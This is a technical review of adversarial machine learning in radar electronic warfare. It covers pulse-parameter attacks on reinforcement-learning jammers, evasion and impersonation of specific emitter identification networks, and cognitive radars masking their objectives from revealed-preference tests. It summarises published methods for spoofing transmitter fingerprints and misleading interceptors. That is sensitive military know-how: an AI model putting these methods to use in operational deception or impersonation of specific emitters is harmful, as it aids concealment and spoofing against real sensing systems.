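A jammer measures a radar's pulses, works out what the radar is doing and chooses a response. In recent research, it often learns how to choose by trial and error. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Jamming Decision-Making*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose that the radar adjust its pulse parameters so that such a jammer chooses badly. Their attack alters the kind of quantities that a receiver records in a PDW, rather than the fine structure of a waveform, which was altered in *Concealed Electronic Countermeasures of Radar Signal with Adversarial Examples*, an earlier paper that Ruibin Zhang and Yunjie Li also worked on.

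### How a jammer learns what to do

The jammer works against a multifunction radar, which uses one antenna to search, track and do other jobs, switching modes as needed. The jammer observes some pulses, infers the radar's state, picks an action such as noise or false targets, and then observes the next pulses. If the radar goes from tracking back to searching, the jamming has probably broken the track, and the jammer can count this as a reward. Reinforcement learning uses such rewards to improve the jammer's policy, the rule that links each observation to an action.

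One common form, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each round it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. γ sets how much future rewards count, and η sets the speed of learning. Suppose the jammer's estimated value for noise against a tracking radar is 2. It tries noise, the radar drops back to searching, and the reward is 10. If the best action against a searching radar has an estimated value of 4, and γ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, the estimate for noise rises to 2 + 0.1(10 + 0.5 × 4 − 2) = 3.

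Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Jamming Strategy Optimization through Dual Q-Learning Model against Adaptive Radar* that a radar which varies its pulse parameters within each mode multiplies the situations a jammer must learn, and that existing jamming methods do worse against it. Six modes with ten parameter settings each would make 60 situations. Their jammer handles this by splitting the decision into two levels. Deep reinforcement learning instead replaces Q-learning's table of estimates with a neural network that can take measured pulse parameters as input.

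The jammer's network assigns a value to each action, and the jammer takes the action with the highest value, so gradient attacks on classifiers carry over, with actions in place of classes. However, some mistakes weaken the jamming more than others. Suppose the network assigns 5.0 to noise, 4.9 to false targets and 0.5 to silence. A tiny change to the input could make the jammer choose false targets instead of noise. This would count as a successful attack, but the jamming would be almost as effective. Making the jammer choose silence would help the radar much more.

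*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and Sakuma, 2024) studies this more demanding kind of attack, which steers a learned policy towards behaviour the attacker wants. The method learns from demonstrations and doesn't need white-box access to the policy. But it assumes that the attacker can interfere with the victim's observations, which a radar can do only through what it transmits.

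### A copied policy and a bounded search

The first part of Zhang, Li and colleagues' method, parameter-guided behaviour cloning, trains a surrogate for the jammer's network. Ordinary behaviour cloning is supervised learning on pairs of observations and actions. It adjusts the surrogate to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, typically by minimising

−Σ log π̂(aᵢ | sᵢ),

where π̂(a | s) is the probability that the surrogate gives to action a after observation s. If the surrogate gives a probability of 0.5 to the action the jammer actually took, that pair adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11.

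A radar has a better chance of collecting such pairs from a jammer than from a passive interceptor, because it can receive the jammer's replies. The radar also knows which pulses it sent, though not exactly how the jammer measured them. A harder problem is that the pairs cover only situations that have already occurred. If the jammer has never received pulses from this radar at a PRI of 150 µs, the surrogate's output for 150 µs is an extrapolation, and a search for unusual parameters may well select such values.

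According to the abstract, the training also aligns the surrogate's parameters with the victim's. If these are the networks' weights, the attacker needs some information about the victim's, which a radar in the field would have no obvious way to get. The attack would then be less of a black-box attack than its description suggests.

The second part, the boundary-constrained adaptive distortion attack, uses the surrogate's gradient to search for misleading pulse parameters. It relies on an adaptive moment-based update. In their usual form, such updates keep a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square, and move each parameter p by

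p ← Clip{p + α · m/√v}.

Dividing by √v makes the size of each step roughly independent of the size of the gradient, which helps when one parameter is in microseconds and another in megahertz. The step size α starts large and shrinks. Suppose the most misleading PRI is 104 µs and the search starts at 100 µs. With fixed steps of 3 µs, the search alternates between 103 and 106 µs. Steps that shrink from 3 to 2 to 1 µs take it to 103, 105 and then 104 µs.

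After every step, the algorithm clips each parameter to its permitted range, but a combination of permitted values can still be impossible. *Radar working mode recognition based on self-attention multi-kernel dilated convolution network* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) simulates a radar that tracks while it scans, with PRIs of 5 to 200 µs and pulse widths of 1 to 20 µs. A 20 µs pulse every 5 µs would satisfy both ranges, but the radar would still be transmitting each pulse when the next three were due to start. A limit on the duty cycle, the share of time spent transmitting, rules this out. The paper sets that limit at 25% for this mode.

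### What the radar stands to gain

Zhang, Li and colleagues report that the chosen parameters disrupted learned jammers in experiments and so improved the radar's detection under jamming. The abstract contains no figures for either effect and does not describe transmitting real pulses.

Detection under jamming is at least the right thing to measure, since it excludes changes in the jammer's action that don't help the radar. The potential gain is also large. If noise jamming raises the noise in the radar's receiver by 20 dB, the detection range falls to 32% of what it was. Shortening every pulse by a fifth at the same peak power reduces the range by only 5.4%, so the change could be worthwhile even if it misled the jammer only some of the time.

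The most important comparison is with random parameter changes within the same limits. Liu and colleagues observe that varying the parameters already weakens ordinary jamming, so some of the improvement might appear without a surrogate or gradient. The abstract doesn't mention such a control. If the jammer also kept learning and noise stopped working against the altered pulses, it would lower its estimate of noise's value and change its policy, and the radar would need a new surrogate.

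A radar can also mislead a jammer without computing a gradient. *GC-DRQN* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a jammer that adjusts its frequency to the pulses it intercepts. The radar sends a cover pulse before its detection pulse and uses reinforcement learning to set the ratio of their widths. The cover pulse takes time and energy from the detection pulse. If it occupied a quarter of a 20 µs transmission, the detection pulse would have 1.25 dB less energy, which would reduce the radar's range by 6.9%.

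### Small changes in physical units

An attacker can change far fewer numbers in a set of PDWs than in an image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, while the emitter recogniser in *A Masked Representation Alignment-Based Self-Supervised Learning Method for Radar Emitter Recognition* takes 192, three for each of 64 pulses. In the linear example, changing each of the 2,048 raw sample values by 0.0024 moved the score by 0.5. With 192 inputs and weights of the same size, each input has to change by 0.026 to move the score as far. If the interceptor has scaled a frequency range of 1,000 MHz to run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.026 in frequency is 26 MHz.

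The radar can't choose even those 192 numbers freely. It often has to hold the PRI and frequency constant over a group of pulses to combine their echoes. If it also keeps the width constant and uses groups of 32 pulses, it can choose only six numbers for a 64-pulse window.

How the interceptor prepares its data can make a change larger or smaller. The same recogniser repeats short recordings to fill its window, so a change to one pulse in a 16-pulse recording enters the network four times. Scaling can also spread a change to the rest of the recording. If the interceptor scales each recording by that recording's smallest and largest values, and the PRIs lie between 990 and 1,010 µs, a single interval of 1,200 µs would compress all the others into the lowest tenth of the scale.

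Measurement error can hide a small change in a single interval, but a steady change across many intervals is much harder to hide. Wu and colleagues simulated errors of 2% to 10%. An error of 5% on a 1,000 µs interval is 50 µs, which would hide a change of 10 µs in that interval. If the errors are independent, averaging 100 intervals reduces the typical error to 5 µs. Errors in arrival time average out even faster, because a late reading lengthens one interval and shortens the next by the same amount. The average of 100 intervals therefore depends only on the first and last arrival times. If each of those is typically wrong by 1 µs, the average is wrong by about 0.014 µs.

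Arrival times also accumulate, which has no counterpart in an image, where changing one pixel leaves the others in place. Suppose a radar lengthens every 1,000 µs interval by 10 µs:

| Later pulse | Original arrival (µs) | New arrival (µs) | Delay (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |
| 10th | 10,000 | 10,100 | 100 |
| 50th | 50,000 | 50,500 | 500 |
| 100th | 100,000 | 101,000 | 1,000 |

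If a radar's pulses are 1,000 µs apart and every interval is lengthened by 10 µs, the delays add up, and the hundredth pulse after the first arrives when the hundred-and-first would have. A limit of 10 µs on the change to each interval allows this. A limit of 10 µs on the change to each arrival time does not, because the second pulse after the first is already 20 µs late. Delaying only one pulse by 10 µs satisfies both limits and produces an interval of 1,010 µs followed by one of 990 µs.

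The accumulation affects the gradient too. If pₖ is the kth interval, the nth arrival time is tₙ = t₀ + p₁ + … + pₙ, and so

∂L/∂pₖ = Σₙ≥ₖ ∂L/∂tₙ.

If a network takes pulse arrival times as input, changing an early interval shifts every later input. But if the interceptor scales each recording's arrival times to run from 0 to 1, stretching all the intervals by the same factor doesn't change the inputs.

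It is also harder to tell in PDW space whether altering a signal has changed its correct label. A slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but Wu and colleagues note that shifting a whole PRI sequence makes it represent a different radar signal. A radar that changes its parameters enough may be operating in another mode, with that mode's limitations.

### Random loss and false pulses

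Most tests of PDW recognisers use accidental damage, such as missing or false pulses. Zhang, He and colleagues simulated an airborne radar with seven modes for searching, tracking or both. Their network takes the arrival time, amplitude, frequency and width of 512 pulses. They trained it on sequences with at most 10% of pulses missing and 10% false, then tested it on 36 combinations of missing and false pulses, each ranging from 0% to 50%. Accuracy was 99.14% on undamaged sequences, 95.11% on average over all the combinations, and 88.23% with 50% missing and 50% false pulses.

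The six comparison networks lost accuracy abruptly once the damage exceeded what they had trained on. Part of the difference comes from the full network's dilated convolutions, which compare pulses some distance apart. Three ordinary layers that each combine three neighbouring values cover 7 pulses, while doubling the spacing at each layer extends this to 15. A version with ordinary convolutions was more accurate up to about 20% damage and less accurate above it. The full network is large, with 374 million weights.

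Other 2026 simulations give similar results. *TRUST-Net* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.71% accuracy with missing pulses, 94.87% with false ones and 89.51% with both. Its network also estimates how uncertain each answer is. *Joint Semantics Embedding and Self-supervised Denoising* (2026) reports more than 90% accuracy in a test where 40% of the pulses were missing, false or otherwise imperfect.

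Zhang, He and colleagues assume that an earlier stage has sorted the pulses perfectly, so every pulse comes from one radar except the false ones they add. In *Physics-guided deep metric learning with continuous time embeddings*, the best network sorted simulated streams with an F1 score of about 0.80 even when only 10% of pulses were missing. A recogniser using that network's output would sometimes receive another radar's pulses, which would form a regular pattern instead of arriving at random.

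The errors are also uneven across modes. As the damage increased, Zhang, He and colleagues' network increasingly confused a velocity-search mode with a mode that measures range while searching. Both use PRIs of 4 to 10 µs, but the first holds one PRI while the second switches among three to five PRIs. A radar in the second mode could imitate the first by holding its PRI constant, but it could then no longer compare PRIs to resolve ambiguous ranges.

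Recognition of single-target and multiple-target tracking stayed above 90% even with 40% pulse loss and 40% false pulses. In the simulation, these two modes have identical ranges of PRI, pulse width and frequency, and differ in whether the beam stays on one target or moves between several. The network therefore probably uses amplitude to distinguish them. A radar that changed only its pulse timing, frequency and width would leave the amplitude differences intact.

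### Why random damage is a weak test

The false pulses in Zhang, He and colleagues' simulation have random timing, amplitudes, frequencies and widths. A network can learn to discount pulses that fit no pattern, so a radar's operators could instead choose false pulses that follow a misleading pattern.

In the linear classifier with 192 inputs, changing every input by 0.026 in the worst direction moves the score by 0.5. If the direction at each input is random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by 0.036, about fourteen times less. A signal with a margin of 0.4 would still be classified correctly after practically every random change of that size, but the worst-case change would cause an error. The ratio between the worst-case and typical random shifts is the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be about 45 for 2,048 raw sample values. Having fewer inputs makes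 a PDW classifier harder to attack in this simple model, but random tests would still greatly understate its vulnerability.

A radar can also try to mislead the jammer's network by leaving out pulses. There are about 288 billion ways to remove five pulses from a sequence of 512, and a random test tries very few of them. Suppose 1% of these removals cause the network to misclassify a particular sequence. In a random test, the network will classify that sequence correctly about 99% of the time, but an attacker who tries 500 random removals on an exact copy of the network has a 99.3% chance of finding one that works. A real attacker would have a surrogate rather than an exact copy, so the removal would also have to fool the jammer's own network.

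Experiments on waveforms support the distinction. *Transformers for Robust Radar Waveform Classification* (2022) reports that convolutional networks classify radar pulses very well in heavy noise but are highly vulnerable to relatively weak adversarial perturbations. Transformers were up to 2.3 times as accurate as convolutional networks under attack and about equally accurate without one. This large relative gain could still leave accuracy low, as an increase from 10% to 23% would.

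As of December 2026, there appear to be no published adversarial tests that directly target a classifier that identifies emitters from pulse descriptor words (PDWs). The attack on learned jamming decisions is the closest, but the system it targets chooses an action rather than identifying a radar. Suitable networks and simulated pulse trains already exist. A useful test would search for the most damaging pulse parameters within a radar's limits, add realistic measurement errors, and compare the result with random changes of the same size.

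## Attacks on the identification of individual radars

Two radars of the same model can transmit identical waveforms with identical timing, so a recogniser that uses only those parameters cannot tell them apart. An interceptor tracking one ship in a fleet needs specific emitter identification, which relies on small, unintended hardware differences. A radar's operators might want to stop the interceptor from recognising a radar it has recorded before. They might also want one radar to pass for another, for example so that a decoy vessel appears to carry a particular warship's radar.

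### Unintended modulation as a fingerprint

In *Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Specific Emitter Identification under Adversarial Attacks*, which appeared in *Remote Sensing* in October 2022, a team from the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha and Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University models the received signal as

r(t) = [A(t) + ΔA(t)] · exp{j[2πf₀t + φ(t) + Δφ(t) + θ₀]} + ν(t).

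A and φ are the intended amplitude and phase modulation, and ΔA and Δφ are the small errors that the hardware adds. Engineers call these errors unintended modulation, and they form the transmitter's fingerprint. The other terms are the frequency offset f₀, the starting phase θ₀ and noise ν.

Some of the errors appear at the pulse edges. One radar might reach full power in 40 ns and another of the same model in 46 ns, a difference of less than one sample for a receiver that samples every 10 ns. Oscillators also differ in frequency. At 10 GHz, an offset of one part per million is 10 kHz, which shifts the phase by 36° over a 10 µs pulse. The offset drifts with temperature, so it is not a permanent mark of the radar. Oscillators also have phase noise, which is random variation in the phase. Its pattern changes from pulse to pulse, so only its typical strength and spectrum can help identify the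 radar.

Amplifiers distort the signal because their output is not exactly proportional to their input. Suppose one amplifier turns an input x into x − 0.05x³ and another turns it into x − 0.06x³. If the receiver scales both signals to a peak of 1, a half-strength input comes out as 0.520 from the first and 0.524 from the second. Noise easily hides a difference that small.

*BladeSEI* tested how noise affects the identification of 12 software-defined radios from a single batch, which sent radar-like pulses across an anechoic chamber. The best network had an F1 score above 0.98 at a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 dB. At 10 dB it scored 0.71 on plain pulses and 0.57 on chirps, and at 0 dB it was close to guessing. The experimenters had even exaggerated the differences between transmitters by sending a 40 MHz chirp through filters set to 20 MHz, because individual filters differ most at the edges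 of their band. They repeated the recordings the next day and again after heating the transmitters on a 70 °C plate, but have not yet tested a network trained in one session on pulses from another.

### A network for three radars

In *Semi-Global Attention and Inter-Class Multi-constraint Enforced Open-Set Radar Emitter Individual Identification*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a network on signals from three unnamed radars, at four frequencies near 16 GHz. The network learns its features from the I/Q samples, whereas older methods measure features such as edges, envelope and phase curves separately.

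The system first finds the pulse with two amplitude thresholds, aligns it in time, pads it to a fixed length and normalises it. Two sets of convolutions then process the pulse, one with short filters for fine detail and one with longer filters that resist noise better, and the network multiplies their outputs. An attention stage then groups similar parts of the pulse and compares them within each group, so it can relate distant parts without comparing every pair.

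The network identified 97.55% of pulses correctly, averaged over the four frequencies, compared with 89.63% and 86.60% for two methods with hand-designed features. However, the third radar's pulses lasted 8.7 µs, while those of the other two lasted 9.8 µs. The padding preserves this difference, so the network could have identified the third radar by pulse width alone. Even if it did so every time, it must have distinguished the other two about 96.3% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

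It is less clear how long the fingerprints last. Xu and colleagues used 30,000 pulses per radar at each frequency, with a PRI of 20 µs, and divided them at random between training and testing. If the pulses were consecutive, the training and test pulses for each radar and frequency came from the same 0.6 seconds.

The system can also reject a pulse that lies too far from every known radar's typical features. With this option, it recognised 91.78% of pulses from known radars and rejected 87.64% of those from unknown ones. The interceptor might therefore record a radar that disturbed its own fingerprint as a new emitter, which would hide the radar's identity but might also attract attention.

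### The 2022 attack on aircraft transponders

The Changsha team described an attack scenario in which an unregistered transmitter perturbs its signal so that the network accepts the transmitter as a registered one. They also described a defence scenario in which the owner trains the network on perturbed signals in advance.

The main dataset contains 6,267 real pulses, which the team says came from the "secondary radars" of 20 civil aircraft. The frequency, 1,090 MHz, shows that the transmitters were transponders, which answer a ground radar's interrogation with coded pulses and do not detect targets themselves. Each sample lasts about 1 µs, and most have a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 dB. Without an attack, the network identified 99.52% of the pulses correctly.

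The team used the single-step gradient-sign attack, projected gradient descent and a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack. At −32 dB, where the perturbation has about 1/1,600 of the signal's power, accuracy fell to 61.72%, 51.20% and 51.36% respectively. It was below 10% at −25 dB and near zero at −22 dB. White noise of the same power, a control missing from the 2023 experiment on time-frequency images, reduced accuracy much less. Training on perturbed signals restored accuracy at −32 dB to between 82% and 90%.

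These perturbations are far weaker than those that change a pulse's apparent modulation. If a radar's total energy is fixed and it keeps its original matched filter, a −22 dB perturbation would reduce its detection range by only 0.16%.

Accuracy varied widely around the average, depending on the aircraft. At −32 dB, the network still identified one aircraft almost perfectly but misidentified every pulse from several others. This variation matters because an interceptor can combine the network's answers over many pulses. If the network were right about half the time for every emitter and its errors were scattered, a vote over 20 pulses would nearly always identify the right emitter. Voting doesn't help when the network misidentifies every pulse from an emitter. An operator could find out whether this was true of its own emitter only by testing the interceptor's network or a good copy of it.

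The experiment favoured the attacker in several ways. *Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Specific Emitter Identification under Adversarial Attacks* describes its three attacks as black-box, but they all use the target network's gradients. The team also added the perturbations to signals already received, so the perturbations never passed through a transmitter, whose own errors may be just as large. The attacker could also compute the perturbations from recordings that already contained the receiver's noise.

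The test also differed from the attack scenario because all 20 transponders were in the training data and any wrong answer counted as a success. The results therefore show that a known emitter could avoid recognition by this network, but they do not show that an unregistered emitter could pass for a chosen one on the list.

The team repeated the test on 20 simulated communication transmitters with very similar hardware errors, and much weaker perturbations were enough. Vulnerability evidently depends on how similar the transmitters are, which is a problem for an interceptor trying to distinguish radars from the same production line.

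The team believed it was the first to study such attacks, but *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 white-box attack by Restuccia and colleagues on Wi-Fi signals and ADS-B, the position reports that aircraft broadcast. As of December 2026, no published attack on the identification of individual radars appears to use recordings of actual radars, and the transponder pulses are the closest substitute.

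### Changing one line of a spectrogram

Wanlong Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SLPA*, propose a single-line pixel attack on specific emitter identification, which changes one line of the spectrogram, or time-frequency image. A line along the time axis would correspond roughly to a weak continuous tone, and a line along the frequency axis to a very short pulse. A transmitter could produce either more easily than an arbitrary pattern of pixels, although the transform's overlapping windows would spread the change into neighbouring lines.

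Finding the right line is the greater difficulty. According to Jie Ma and colleagues, the attacker has to query the victim's system, which they consider impractical because the victim won't cooperate. Against a passive interceptor, a radar would have to query a surrogate and rely on the attack transferring to the interceptor.

### Hiding an identity and imitating another

Jie Ma and colleagues compared attacks designed to cause any error with attacks designed to imitate one chosen device. They used ten LoRa devices, which are low-power radios for sensors. Their network was 97.6% accurate without an attack. A perturbation at −30 dB designed to cause any error cut this to 5.2%. At the same power, with a perturbation designed to imitate a chosen device, the network gave that device's label to only 21.3% of packets. The share rose to 71.6% at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB, where the perturbation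 is over 300 times as strong as at −30 dB. By the published formula, these shares include the chosen device's own packets, about a tenth of the total, so the share of other devices' packets given that label at −30 dB was below 21.3%.

They also tried a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every packet without having to calculate a new one each time. It caused 81.7% errors even when the attacker had different devices and a different type of network. Its success levelled off at 90% because, at high power, the network assigned every packet to the same device, which was correct for that device's own packets. The two-thirds ceiling in the 2023 results on radar waveforms probably has the same cause.

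All these tests added the perturbation directly to the spectrogram that the network received. The altered packets crossed the network's decision boundary, but they did not necessarily resemble the chosen device's signals in any other way. An interceptor that used a different network or measured the frequency offset might not make the same mistake. A more reliable imitation would have to copy the device's hardware errors.

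Copying a radar's transmitter errors is hard because the imitator's own transmitter adds errors too. If the imitator records the target's signal and replays it, the interceptor receives a signal with both transmitters' errors. For example, if the target transmits 3 kHz too high and the imitator 5 kHz too high, the replayed signal is 8 kHz too high. To match the target, the imitator must start with an error-free signal and shift it down by 2 kHz, which requires knowing both offsets. Any error in the receiver that measured the target also ends up in the copy.

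An attacker can correct for its own radio's errors when the errors add. *Stay Connected, Leave no Trace* (2020) describes an attack on Wi-Fi fingerprints that consist of a phase offset on each of the channel's many subcarriers. The attackers measured their own radio's offsets with a second receiver, then captured one packet from the target and added the difference to their own transmissions. The imitation worked wherever they were in range of the access point. To hide a fingerprint, they added a random phase to each subcarrier, which requires no measurement of either device.

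If the attacker can't measure its own errors, a colluding receiver can help it train the network that generates the false signals, as in *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025). However, the attacker also needs to know the victim classifier's structure and parameters.

*Replicating the Signature* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026) describes an attack that needs no access to the victim's receiver or classifier. A neural network estimates eight hardware errors from a captured Bluetooth signal, including frequency offset and I/Q imbalance, and the attacker builds those errors into a new message. The network can be trained without the true error values because a signal generator can rebuild the captured signal from the estimates. In tests that included transmissions over the air, they report targeted success rates over 80% better than existing methods.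 Imitation is therefore harder than hiding, but feasible for small communication devices.

An interceptor can make hiding harder by giving its network spectrograms instead of raw samples. *Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* derives conditions under which a perturbation of the raw samples, designed to transfer between networks, hardly changes the spectrogram. Under those conditions, the perturbation's energy lies mostly at low or high frequencies and the useful fingerprint lies in between, so a network that uses the spectrogram's magnitudes should keep working. The result does not cover perturbations aimed at the spectrogram itself, such as the single-line attack.

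### How far the evidence applies to radars

Nearly all the evidence on imitation comes from communication devices, whose signals last much longer than a radar pulse. The eight opening chirps of a LoRa packet, which Jie Ma and colleagues use for identification, last about 8 ms, roughly 8,000 times as long as a transponder sample. Edges make up a much larger part of a short pulse than of a long signal, and an imitator has to reproduce them within nanoseconds.

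High power also makes imitation harder. A Bluetooth chip's errors are mostly simple offsets that another transmitter can correct digitally. In a high-power radar, the final amplifier adds much of the distortion after the last point at which digital correction is possible. Suppose the target's pulses overshoot their flat top by 5% at the start. An imitator whose amplifier is already at its limit can copy the overshoot only by reducing the rest of the pulse to 95% of full amplitude, which reduces its detection range by about 2.4%. The imitator also has to measure how its amplifier behaves at full power, which may change as the amplifier heats up.

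A scanning beam gives the interceptor only brief periods of strong signal. A radar with a 2° beam that turns once every four seconds illuminates a given point for about 22 ms per turn, or 22 pulses at a PRI of 1,000 µs. Between those periods, the interceptor receives only leakage from the antenna's sidelobes. If the leakage is 30 dB weaker, a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 dB drops to 5 dB. At that level, the best network in *BladeSEI* would do badly even without an attack.

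The interceptor may therefore have few usable pulses for training. The Changsha team trained on roughly 220 pulses per transponder, and Xu and colleagues on 24,000 per radar at each frequency. Ten turns of this beam would yield only 220 strong pulses. A network trained on so few examples may be easier to mislead than the published ones. But an imitator that has to intercept the target's signal from a distance faces the same shortage, and errors in its estimate of the fingerprint would appear in every pulse it sends.

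## How an adaptive radar can hide what it is optimising

An interceptor may identify the radar tracking it without knowing how that radar decides what to transmit. A cognitive radar adapts its waveform or beam to the target's behaviour, typically to maximise some measure of performance with limited resources. If the target's side can infer this measure, it can predict the radar's next choice and plan its jamming. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry proposed in *How Can a Cognitive Radar Mask Its Cognition?* (2021) that the radar deliberately choose slightly worse settings to make the measure harder to infer. They extended the method to noisy measurements in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022).

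The interceptor in this work applies a statistical test to the radar's choices over many rounds, rather than using a neural classifier. The radar therefore has to mislead it through those choices, not through the pulse-level changes that might mislead a learned jammer. Unlike a radar using an LPI waveform, this one does not try to avoid detection.

### Inferring a goal from choices

The test comes from the economic theory of revealed preference, which infers what a consumer wants from what the consumer buys at different prices. If α is the list of prices and β the list of quantities, a rational consumer with one dollar chooses β to

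maximise u(β) subject to α·β ≤ 1.

Here the utility u ranks the possible purchases, and α·β is their total cost. An economist who sees only the prices and purchases can ask whether any utility would explain them. In machine learning, this is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward behind observed actions.

In the radar version, the interceptor is the target, for example a drone with a receiver. In each round, the target chooses a manoeuvre and the radar adapts its waveform. The probe α describes how unpredictable the target's motion is in each of several components, and the response β describes how precisely the radar measures each component. The budget limits the radar's signal-to-noise ratio, so the same precision takes up more of the budget in a component where the motion is more erratic.

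The economist Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to test such data. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, gives the theorem and a proof. Some increasing utility explains the data exactly when there are numbers φₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that, for every pair of rounds k and s,

φₛ − φₖ ≤ λₖ αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ).

The number φₖ stands for the utility of the response in round k, and λₖ for the extra utility a slightly larger budget would have given. A standard linear programme can check whether such numbers exist.

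Suppose the interceptor uses the probes (1, 2) and (2, 1). Each response below costs exactly 1 in its own round, but the cost of each in the other round differs:

| Response in round 1 | Response in round 2 | Cost of each in the other round | Fits a utility maximiser? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.8) | 1.7 | yes |
| (0.2, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.8 | no |

In the first row, each of the radar's responses would have exceeded its budget in the other round, so its choices don't conflict. Both are exactly optimal for the utility β(1)^⅔ + β(2)^⅔, for example.

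In round 1 of the second row, the radar could have chosen (0.4, 0.2), using 0.8 of its budget, and used the remaining 0.2 for more precision. Since it chose (0.2, 0.4), it must prefer that response. Its choice in round 2 implies the opposite preference. Afriat's inequalities become φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −0.2λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −0.2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −0.2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive.

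Passing the test over two rounds is weak evidence. A radar that divided its budget at random would pass with these probes eight times out of nine. Some probes, such as (1, 2) and (2, 4), could never expose a contradiction, because the radar's first response would exceed its budget in the second round. Krishnamurthy describes a method for choosing probes that makes the interceptor less likely to mistake a non-adaptive radar for an adaptive one.

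If the data pass, they usually fit many utilities. Each valid set of φs and λs defines one of them:

û(β) = minₖ {φₖ + λₖ αₖ·(β − βₖ)}.

The interceptor can keep the whole set and predict a range of responses to a new probe, or pick one utility near the middle of the set as its best estimate.

### Pushing the true utility to the edge

The masking method aims to make the radar's true utility a poor candidate within that set. Let βₖ* be the best response in round k, and let M be the margin by which the true utility satisfies Afriat's inequalities. The radar chooses responses that

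minimise Σ[u(βₖ*) − u(βₖ)] subject to αₖ·βₖ ≤ 1 and M(β) ≤ (1 − η) M(β*).

The sum is the utility the radar gives up, and η sets the amount of masking, from none at η = 0 to full at η = 1. A passage in the 2022 paper reverses this scale, but the paper's figures and Krishnamurthy's later account match the equations.

A small example shows what masking costs. Take the same two probes and the utility √β(1) + √β(2). For each response, the slope of the utility gives a straight-line estimate of the other response's utility. The margin is the amount by which this estimate exceeds the true value. If the radar treats the two rounds symmetrically, the results are:

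| η | Response in round 1 | Response in round 2 | Margin | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.667, 0.167) | (0.167, 0.667) | 0.306 | none |
| 0.5 | (0.574, 0.213) | (0.213, 0.574) | 0.153 | 0.5% |
| 1 | (0.333, 0.333) | (0.333, 0.333) | 0 | 5.7% |

The first half of the masking reduces utility only slightly because utility hardly changes near its maximum. A small deviation from the optimum reduces the margin roughly in proportion to the size of the deviation, but reduces utility only in proportion to the square of that size.

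The half-masked responses are also optimal for a different utility, with an exponent of 0.3 instead of the square root's 0.5, so an interceptor could infer a plausible but wrong utility. Even the fully masked responses pass Afriat's test, since each costs exactly 1 in both rounds. In this example, masking hides the radar's utility without making the radar look irrational.

That may harm the interceptor less than the margin suggests. If the radar keeps masking in the same way, the wrong utility may predict the radar's next response better than the true one. But the interceptor would still misjudge which kind of interference would hurt the radar most.

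Pattanayak and colleagues describe the margin in two ways, and the difference matters a great deal when there are more than two rounds. Their printed formula measures how far the inequalities must shift before all of them reverse. They also describe the margin as the distance to the edge of the feasible set, which would depend only on the tightest inequality. By that definition, a radar could reach zero margin by giving the same response in just two of 50 rounds, which would hide very little.

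The radar may want to hide its resource limit instead. In *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the same researchers consider an interceptor that knows the radar's utility and tries to infer the limit. The radar still maximises its utility in each round, but under slightly altered limits kept as close as possible to the real ones.

### Masking when the measurements are noisy

An interceptor that measures the radar's responses with errors can't apply Afriat's test directly, because noise alone could produce a contradiction. Instead, it calculates the smallest correction to the costs that would make the data pass. If the correction is larger than noise would plausibly explain, the detector classifies the radar as non-adaptive. Pattanayak and colleagues prove that the detector misclassifies a true utility maximiser with probability at most γ, the significance level the interceptor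 has chosen.

The radar tries to raise the chance of that mistake. In the form used by the published algorithm, it minimises

Σ[u(βₖ*) − u(βₖ)] − w · P(correction for u exceeds the threshold),

where w sets how much utility the radar will give up for masking. The algorithm shifts all the responses up or down at random, compares the objective at two opposite shifts, and moves towards the better one. It needs only two evaluations per step, however many responses there are.

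However, P concerns the correction needed for the radar's true utility, u, which the interceptor doesn't know, so it is not the probability that the interceptor's detector makes the mistake. The detector searches for whichever utility needs the smallest correction, and that correction can't be larger than the one for u. Pattanayak and colleagues note that the masked response approaches a constant as w grows. A constant response passes Afriat's test, so the detector would still classify the radar as adaptive with a probability of at least 1 − γ. The method therefore makes the true utility look implausible, but it doesn't necessarily make the radar look non-adaptive.

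### The simulations

Pattanayak and colleagues simulated probes and responses as lists of numbers, without generating or transmitting any waveforms. Each run had 50 rounds, and each probe and response had four components. For waveform adaptation, they drew the probe components at random between 0.2 and 2.5 and tried two utilities, the sum of square roots and the sum of squares. They also simulated a radar dividing its beam among four targets. In that simulation, the interceptor knew the utility and tried to infer the limit on total beam intensity.

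Without measurement noise, the radar's loss rose with η in every case. Pattanayak and colleagues conclude that a small loss is enough to largely mask the strategy, and the two-round example supports this for moderate masking.

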